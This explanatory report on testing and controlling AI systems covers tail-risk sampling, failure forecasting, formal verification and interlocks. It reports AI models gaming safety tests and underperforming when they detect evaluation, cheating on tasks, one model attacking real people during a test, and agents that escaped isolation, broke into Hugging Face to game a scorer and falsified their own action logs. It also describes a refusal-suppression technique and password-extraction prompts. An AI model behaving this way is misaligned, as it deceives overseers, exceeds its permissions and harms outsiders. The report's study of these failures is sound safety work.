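Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated many times. They gave five small, openly available models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 percent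 produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached only 64 percent, a difference between the two models that the single-answer test did not detect. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3 to 18 percent.

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and over so many answers even rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made mistakes much less often than that, but some of the 74 percent could still be false alarms.

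Angell and colleagues then found a way to measure these probabilities with fewer answers. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. The copy gives harmful answers often, and the testers correct for this by weighting each one:

weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability of the answer from the unsafe copy

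Suppose 100 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the real model would give each of them a thousandth as often as the copy does. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then (100 × 0.001) / 500, or 0.0002. A tester who questioned the real model directly would need 5,000 answers on average to see one harmful answer. In the researchers' experiments, the weighted estimates matched direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers of a closed model would need the developer's help.

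They also used it to find out how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19 percent in Phi-4. Testing each request in only one form can therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a harmful answer.

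A large enough collection of rewordings was more predictable. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk on 30 percent of the collection and used that estimate to predict the worst cases in the rest, with good results. This was a fairly easy test because they split the collection at random. Most of the queries in the rest were therefore rewordings of requests already in the first part, and a new kind of request is much harder to predict.

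### A kind of input the test never contained

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real users' prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Model size made no clear difference. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the true worst-case probability was about 60 times the forecast.

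Leaving out a small remainder, they split the error in the forecast into three parts:

forecast − actual = *T* + *C* − *G*

*T* is noise from having only a few high scores to fit. It affects every model in the same way, except in scale, and usually makes the forecast too high. *C* comes from curvature in the true scores, which makes the forecast too low if they bend upwards from the line and too high if they bend downwards. *G* appears when use includes a risky kind of input that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

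In a game built to show how *G* arises, a model's instructions contain a secret password that it must never reveal, and each prompt tries to extract it. Nearly all the prompts are moderately difficult, but about 3 in 1,000 come from a program that searched for wording especially likely to succeed. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a later set of 891 usually contains at least one. The testers fit their line to ordinary attempts. It may describe those attempts perfectly, but the most dangerous prompts follow a different line that starts much higher, and nothing in the test reveals it. A more sophisticated forecasting method would also fail if the model's responses to common prompts reveal little about its responses to rare ones.

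The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only a third of the time, probably because the queries for each substance all came from a single instruction and so were more alike than those of real users. A general-purpose model receives many more kinds of input than a narrow one, so a test of any practical size will miss more of them.

The 3/*n* rule doesn't have this weakness, because it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed and already allows for rare kinds of input that a random test missed. A developer must therefore choose between a reliable limit that is usually too loose to be useful and a sharper forecast that depends on the rare cases resembling the common ones.

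### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of improving the forecast of its failures. They asked whether training could make those failures as regular as the stress in a boiler's wall, so that rare failures would follow the same trend as common near misses.

To train the model, they randomly split a large collection of inputs into a small set representing the test and a large set representing use. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small set and measure how far it misses the highest scores in the large one. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared error, split the inputs again and repeat. Because the splits keep changing, the model has to become predictable in general rather than on one particular test.

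This training could make a model fail more often, because a model that fails reliably is also predictable. In one run without a safeguard, the error fell by almost 90 percent, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The researchers prevented this by letting each score influence the training only in the direction that lowers that score.

In the password game, the method cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to reduce the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model. In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 1 layout in 700 contained many traps. The method cut the squared error there by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to do the task well cut it by a factor of 15. Correcting the remaining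 bias in the forecasts raised these factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. Before that correction, the method had reduced the error itself, which is the square root of the squared error, by a factor of about 4 in the grid, compared with about 8 in the password game.

The method's success in the password game is of limited use, because the same training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, and developers have little need for an accurate forecast of a failure so unlikely. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the harder task of improving the forecast while changing the model as little as possible. The squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the real toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets. Their first attempts on the real prompts had left the models unable to reply normally.

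The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. The training also needs a large sample that includes the rare kinds of input, which the researchers had because they designed those inputs or had real examples. A developer with such a sample could also put the rare inputs in the test. The method is therefore least useful against kinds of failure that nobody has imagined, but it is well suited to making many forecasts from small tests of similar tasks.

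### When the model can recognise a test

All these methods assume that a machine behaves in use as it did in the test. Most older machines, such as boilers, can't detect a test. A few could, but only because someone had built them to, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions under laboratory conditions. Recent AI models can often recognise tests although nobody set out to give them that ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

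According to O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, some models have changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being tested, either by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or by appearing more cooperative than they are. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

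If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, it has two failure rates, one in tests and one in use. A million tests without a failure put the rate in tests below 3 in a million but leave the rate in use unknown. A billion tests would only measure the rate in tests more precisely. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness undermines tests as evidence, and that it will become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

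The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one such test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. AISI published its findings in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

The figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. To judge that, we would also need to know how often it considers the possibility of a test during real work. If it did so in 90 percent of ordinary conversations too, this would hardly help distinguish the two. The model may also consider the possibility without believing it, and the figure covers a single test of a version that AISI examined before release.

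It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not a test seems likely. If a model is fully aware but still invariant, its tests remain valid. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. An AI judge studied readings of the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

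### Does the suspicion change behaviour?

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. We would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when someone is watching.

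They then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between behaviour in tests and in use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might, for example, continue despite a warning in order to finish the task.

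In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison used a single task, the work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

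The two studies may be consistent, because the line in the second one told the model not only that it was being tested but also that the test was about behaviour, which is the kind of information that mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's study. If this reading is right, the danger grows as models become better at guessing what a test is for. A model that guesses badly may look less safe in tests than it is, while one that guesses well may look safer than it is. peralice found a hint of this second problem. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task whose flaws nobody had planted.

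Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model thinks the situation is unreal. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model says about being in a simulation. A failed test deserves more weight than a clean one, because a model that wrongly takes real events for a test can do real damage.

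Developers can partly fix the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from use, or by measuring the difference. A tester can run the same task with and without a statement of its purpose, as peralice did, and report both results. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment, monitoring and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests. Records of real use avoid the artificiality of tests and show the mix of tasks that customers bring. Waymo established the safety of its cars in much this way, by measuring crashes as it expanded. But a misleading summary is harder to notice than a crash and may go undetected for months. Someone has also already relied on the result by the time a developer counts a failure in real use.

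## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

Even a billion successful tests can leave most inputs untried, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Suppose a program calculates what pressure a boiler should hold, using a method too complicated to follow, and its last line replaces any answer above 8 bar with 8. We then know that the program can never output a pressure above 8 bar, without testing it or understanding the rest of it.

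A proof shows only that a stated property holds in a model of the world. This one does not show that 8 bar is safe for the boiler, and it assumes that the computer runs the last line as written. If the pressure gauge reads 2 bar too low, the boiler will reach 10 bar even though the proof is correct. Stability proofs for early adaptive controllers had the same weakness, because their models left out a lag in the real machine.

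### Every encounter with an aircraft ahead

One of the best cases for proof in a learned system is ACAS Xu, which helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. It advises the aircraft to turn or to carry on, depending on a nearby aircraft's position and motion. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers to store. So engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

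Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The 300 units between the inputs and the outputs do simple arithmetic. The five outputs score the possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the 3/*n* rule would only have put the failure rate below 2 in a million for encounters like the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead proved properties of the networks. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and the five inputs are within set ranges. Proving this for all 42 networks to which it applied took less than eight hours of computing.

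The paper's program, Reluplex, searches for an input that would break the property. Each of the network's 300 units multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If we knew which units were "on" (had a positive sum) and which were "off", the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method could quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

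Reluplex avoids most of them by working out the limits of each sum. Suppose a unit computes 2*x* − *y* + 1, where *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1. The sum is never below 0, so the unit never changes it and needs no "off" case. If the unit computes 2*x* − *y* instead, the sum can lie between −1 and 2, and the program may have to examine both the "on" and "off" cases. Choosing one case narrows the limits for later units. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units into two cases, the limits settled all the others. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, no such input exists.

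The search also found faults. In one network, it found an input with a large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left" for which the network's advice differed from the table's, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed in 35 networks. The engineers decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the stated property rather than in the networks.

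These proofs cover only the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision. Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates, so a small error could in principle make it miss an input that breaks the property. The researchers kept the rounding errors small but did not claim to have ruled out such a miss.

### Larger networks, smaller claims

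Researchers compare their verification programs in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 programs and 30 sets. Three of those programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each. Some of the same problems had originally taken days, and others had never been finished.

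The table gives the 2026 results of the winning program, α,β-CROWN, on five sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | What each property covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of encounters | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Safety checks for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of one sentence | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
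| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, with tiny changes to its pixels | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One picture, with changes to between one and all of its pixels | 18 proved |

VGGNet-16 is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but the claims about it are much narrower. A typical claim is that the network will give a particular photograph the same label if certain pixels change slightly, which does not cover other photographs. The claims are narrow partly because of computing time, but also because engineers lack a way to state a broader property. They can describe "an aircraft directly ahead" by giving ranges for five numbers, but nobody can describe "a picture of a pedestrian" by giving a range for each of 150,528 pixel values.

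Small networks can also be hard to verify. Vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, and the ones in the competition have only two or three layers. The properties allow each pixel value to change by no more than 1/255 of its full range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, yet the winner settled only 123 of the 200 problems. Another program, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200. But the team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed this set of problems, had removed most of the properties known to be false, so the set would do little to reveal a program that wrongly returned "proved" every time.

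### Why language is harder

Proof is also harder for text because text inputs have no useful order. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every text up to the chosen length. A proof becomes feasible when a short rule, such as "three letters followed by four digits", describes the permitted texts, because the verifier can then reason about the rule. Most of what people type into a chatbot follows no such rule.

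The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid the problem by representing each sentence as 30 numbers. Their designers took sentences from conversations about medical advice and about whether a user is talking to a robot, then generated rewordings with the same meaning. They drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the rewordings of a sentence and checked whether the classifier labeled every point in it correctly. In 61 percent of cases, the classifier mislabeled at least one point. Some of the mislabeled points may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also leave out the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

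Researchers have begun to verify parts of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a model to interpret it. They proved limits on how far such a substitute can differ from the original when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. Most of their results concern GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of single attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. These proofs, too, hold only for small changes around particular inputs.

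Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. To join the results into one proof, they would have to show that everything one layer can output lies within the range they verified for the next. At one layer they checked, the verified range was about five times too small.

A better verifier would solve only part of the problem, because it still could not prove a property that the model lacks. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases. No method could prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases, though developers can train models to be less sensitive to such changes and then try again. Ladner and Althoff did this with one of the simplified networks and cut its proven maximum error by about 90 percent.

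### What Rice's theorem rules out

Faster computers and better training might remove these obstacles, but some researchers argue that a more fundamental one will remain. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. Behaviour means the answers a program gives, so the theorem does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

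Suppose a tool could determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs "delete". Take any program A, and write a new program that runs A, ignores its result, and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs "delete" if A finishes, and otherwise outputs nothing. Applying the tool to the new program would therefore show whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so no such tool can exist.

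*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a rule turns each version of a system into the next, and some safe versions have safe successors while others do not. If the rule depends only on how a version behaves, then whether the next version will be as safe as the current one is also a property of behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and no method can decide, for every version, whether safety will survive the next change.

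Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no system can be both general and persistently certifiable as safe. Developers might certify one version, but they could certify all later ones only if the system's behaviour had stopped changing. The system would then no longer be general under the paper's definition, which requires both the ability to compute anything a computer can and open-ended self-modification.

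In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a way round Rice's theorem. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs fit what people want. They would instead build systems from a finite set of operations that designers have proved to be aligned, and require every system to halt after a finite number of steps.

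Guaranteeing that a program halts would not be enough by itself. For example, a program could accept a number *n*, run program A for *n* steps, and answer "delete" if A has finished by then and "keep" if it has not. This program always halts, but it answers "delete" for some *n* if and only if A eventually finishes, so no general method can tell whether such a program will ever answer "delete". The proposal relies more on the proven operations than on halting, although designers would also need to prove that the operations are safe in combination. An agent that can read files and send email might leak a password even if each operation is harmless alone.

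Gumbau Mezquita replies that considering only finite, halting machines shifts the difficulty to systems that modify themselves. Exhaustive search can in principle settle a property of any one fixed, finite machine, but no method can certify properties across all finite machines, and a self-modifying system might become any of them.

### One program or all programs

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must work for every program. An engineer needs a proof for only one program, and can choose one that makes the proof easy. The boiler program at the start of this section is an example. Anyone who reads it can see that it never commands more than 8 bar, even though no tool can decide this for every program.

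The same is true of some programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose the boiler program replaces its complicated part every night, and its rewriting rule always keeps the last line. The program's behaviour may never stop changing, but no version will output a setting above 8 bar. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is compatible with this, because it shows only that no method can judge every version a rule might be applied to. The claim that only unchanging systems can be certified goes further than the theorem.

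Limiting how a system can change itself need not reduce the number of tasks it can do. The X-15's autopilot constantly adjusted itself but had a single job, while a language model can draft contracts, translate and write software with the same parameters from one day to the next. Gumbau Mezquita might answer that a system which cannot remove its last line is not fully general, and the paper does describe such limits as a sacrifice. This argument has more force for agents that keep notes or write programs that change what they do later, but even there it concerns how freely a system can change itself rather than how many tasks it can do.

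A model with fixed parameters on a computer with limited memory is also a finite machine, so exhaustive search could in principle settle its properties, but the search may be impossibly long in practice. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and the number of possible short texts is far larger. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of networks like those in ACAS Xu is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof concerns the worst case, so a particular check may still succeed, and Reluplex examined far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

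For today's general-purpose models, the computation the search requires and the difficulty of stating what people want are therefore more serious obstacles than Rice's theorem. Both grow as models become more general, because the verifier has to cover more kinds of input and each new task needs its own precise statement of what would count as acceptable.

### Checking work that nobody understands

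Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor able to judge everything a general system does would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

A checker can escape this regress by requiring a proof with every piece of work and judging only whether that proof is valid. It will reject some good work for which nobody has found a proof, but engineers can often accept that, because it is better to waste money by rejecting a sound boiler than to risk lives by accepting a bad one. The checker can also be far simpler than the system that produced the work, because following the steps of a proof is much easier than finding them.

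Researchers already use this arrangement with AI systems. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. A small core program, called the kernel, does the final check by applying fixed rules of logic. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used AI tools to write their paper's proofs in Lean and also reviewed the AI-assisted work themselves.

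To know whether a theorem proved in this way is true, a reader has to trust the checker but doesn't have to trust the AI system or understand its reasoning. A fault in the checker's kernel, or in the computer running it, could let a false proof through. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and other people can run the same proof through independently written checkers.

The reader also has to trust the statement of the theorem. Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one mathematicians had in mind. Suppose the theorem is meant to establish that a program sorts any list of numbers, but the Lean version only requires the output to be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Someone who knows the subject must read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof adds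 no extra assumptions. This takes much less work than following the whole proof, but the kernel cannot do it.

The verifiers for neural networks do not yet offer this kind of assurance. When one reports that a property is false, it supplies an input that breaks the property, so anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. But users mostly have to trust a large and complicated program when it reports that a property is true. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 programs received penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid example, and the winner received one of these penalties. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for verifiers.

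Such proofs would matter more as AI systems write the verifiers too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to build Vibecheck, the program that came second, over two months. It received no penalties, which is a good record but still evidence from testing. With a separate checker, users would not need to care who or what had written the verifier.

The same arrangement can control a general-purpose model that writes software, if someone can state what the software must do. The model could deliver a program with a proof that it meets the statement, and a small checker could accept or reject the pair. The model's breadth would then matter little, because the checker would deal only with this program and this statement. But the checker would not catch faults that the statement fails to rule out. For example, a proof that a compiler correctly translates every valid program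 would not have revealed that the compiler tested in *SpecBench* accepted invalid ones.

A proof checker like Lean also has no control over how an agent finds a proof. If the agent broke into someone else's computers to get more processing power for its search, Lean would still accept the proof as long as every step was valid.

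## Do interlocks and emergency stops still work?

Engineers rely on interlocks and emergency stops to prevent harm while a machine is running. These should suit general-purpose systems, because a device can cut the power without information about the machine's task.

### Five conditions for an interlock

The relief valve on a boiler is a sound interlock because it meets five conditions:

1. It senses the danger directly. The steam itself pushes on the valve.
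2. It acts without passing through the controller. The valve needs no signal from the burner's controls.
3. It is simple enough to test fully. An inspector can raise the pressure until the valve opens and note the reading.
4. It leads to a safe state. The steam escapes and the pressure falls back within the limit.
5. The machine cannot alter it. A boiler has no means of tightening the valve's spring.

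Engineers rarely had to think about the last condition. Steamboat crews tampered with their safety valves, but the engines never did.

### The sum behind a light curtain

A light curtain guards an opening in the fence around a factory robot. A row of light beams crosses the opening, and if anyone breaks a beam, a relay cuts the power to the robot's motors and springs clamp its brakes. The arm still takes a moment to stop, so engineers place the curtain far enough away that a person walking through it can't reach the arm in that time:

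distance = approach speed × stopping time + allowance

A person is usually assumed to walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the light curtain and the robot together take 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. The curtain's distance from the danger must also include an allowance for how far a hand can reach between the beams before the curtain detects it. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard on placing such guards, bases this allowance on the narrowest object the curtain reliably detects. For a curtain that detects anything 30 millimetres wide, the allowance is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres, so the curtain must stand at least 0.93 metres from the danger.

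A robot that repeats one weld all day and a robot that plans its own work need the same distance if they take the same time to stop, because the calculation doesn't include the robot's intelligence. It does depend on physical differences. A heavy load lengthens the stopping time, so engineers measure the worst case. If a robot on wheels moves towards the person at 1 metre per second until it stops, the gap closes at 2.6 metres per second, and the distance before the allowance rises to 1.3 metres. The curtain also gives no protection against a part that the robot throws across the room. A wider range of actions therefore weakens this interlock only if it adds new physical ways of hurting someone.

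### When software replaced the hardware

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner trace the accidents partly to a decision about interlocks.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, offered the same two kinds of treatment. AECL and a French partner had based it on an accelerator that could work without a computer, and the Therac-20's computer only made it more convenient to use. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks blocked unsafe operation.

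AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Software did many of the safety checks instead. The same program set up the beam and checked that the set-up was safe, so a single fault could create a danger and prevent its detection. The machine still had a circuit to cut the power, but it responded to hardware malfunctions.

The software was also too complicated to test fully. One person had written it over several years, with very little documentation. It ran several tasks at once that shared memory without proper coordination, which causes faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order. AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had been through 2,700 hours of use. By the 3/*n* rule, 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that failures came less often than about once in 900 hours. Yet AECL's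 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining software errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch and changed it. A consultant to the clinic recommended a sensor to measure the position of the turntable, which moved different equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. In November 1985 Canada's radiation protection authority asked for more hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed before AECL recalled the machine in 1987. AECL's corrections included the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit, independent of the computer, that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

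Related faults later turned up in the Therac-20's software, including one connected with a Therac-25 accident. They had injured nobody because the older machine still had its hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to one cause is usually a serious mistake, and AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. But the two machines had similar faults and the same two uses, so the interlocks very likely explain much of the difference in injuries.

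Engineers designed the Therac-20's interlocks without knowing about those software faults, because they only had to know that a wrongly set beam could injure a patient. Designing an interlock therefore requires a list of dangers, which can be much shorter than a list of their possible causes. This is encouraging for learned systems, whose faults nobody can list in advance, as long as the dangers are few and measurable.

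### A robot that falls when the power goes

A factory arm bolted to the floor has an obvious safe state, because its brakes hold it still without power. A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes it fall. If a robot of height *L* toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably fold at the joints and land more slowly, but it could still badly hurt anyone beside it.

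ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation within the committee had begun. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in someone's home. A second part will cover fitting the robots into particular applications.

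One way to avoid the fall is a controlled stop, in which the controller brings the robot to a stable position before the power goes off. Another is for the robot to kneel or sit when a person comes near, so that it can lose power without toppling, but this requires detecting the person from far enough away. If kneeling takes 3 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time. The standing robot could fall on anyone within 1.7 metres, so it has to detect the person at least 6.5 metres away, about seven times the distance in the light-curtain example.

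Both methods make the emergency stop less independent of the robot's control system, because the robot can't kneel unless its balance controller is working. If that controller has failed, engineers still have to cut the power and let the robot fall, so they also need to keep people out of the area where it could land.

A legged robot falls when its power is cut because it needs power to balance, not because it is general-purpose. A robot with two arms on a heavy, four-wheeled base could do many of the same jobs and would stay upright with the power off. The X-15 rocket plane did only one job, and it had no safe state in mid-air either. Generality contributes indirectly, because a maker who wants one robot to work wherever people do has a reason to give it legs.

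### What to cut off when the machine is software

An AI agent working on a computer acts on the world through network connections and credentials such as passwords and access keys. These are its actuators, in place of the motors that an interlock would disconnect in an ordinary machine. An interlock for an agent can block the connections, withhold the credentials, or stop the model from producing any more output.

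A complete block can be a very good interlock. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, however skilled it is. But most useful work needs some connection, and the interlock then has to separate harmful uses from useful ones. A pressure of 12 bar is too high for a 10-bar boiler whatever the steam is for, but whether an email is harmful can depend on its purpose. An email with a spreadsheet attached may be a monthly report to an accountant or a theft of the company's data, and a device that only counts messages or measures their size can't distinguish the two. Another AI model could read the email and judge its purpose, but nobody can test that model fully.

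OpenAI isolates a model most during research, before employees use it for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes these safeguards, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think that alignment can yet prevent harm by itself. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, and on classifiers that check requests and actions.

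### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on the week of 7 to 13 July.

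The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received an impossible task by mistake. They were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Two of the five conditions clearly failed. The first was that the machine must not be able to alter its interlock. The agents' isolation depended partly on a shared internal service whose contents they could change. They also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. These changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But such records can still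 mislead a person who uses them to decide when to stop an agent, just as a gauge would mislead a boiler operator if the boiler could move its needle.

The other was direct sensing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. 日本時事新聞 reports that the shared service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. The evaluation that led to the attack did not start until 8 July.

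In response, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned the network so that no single breach should give an agent access to the internet. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

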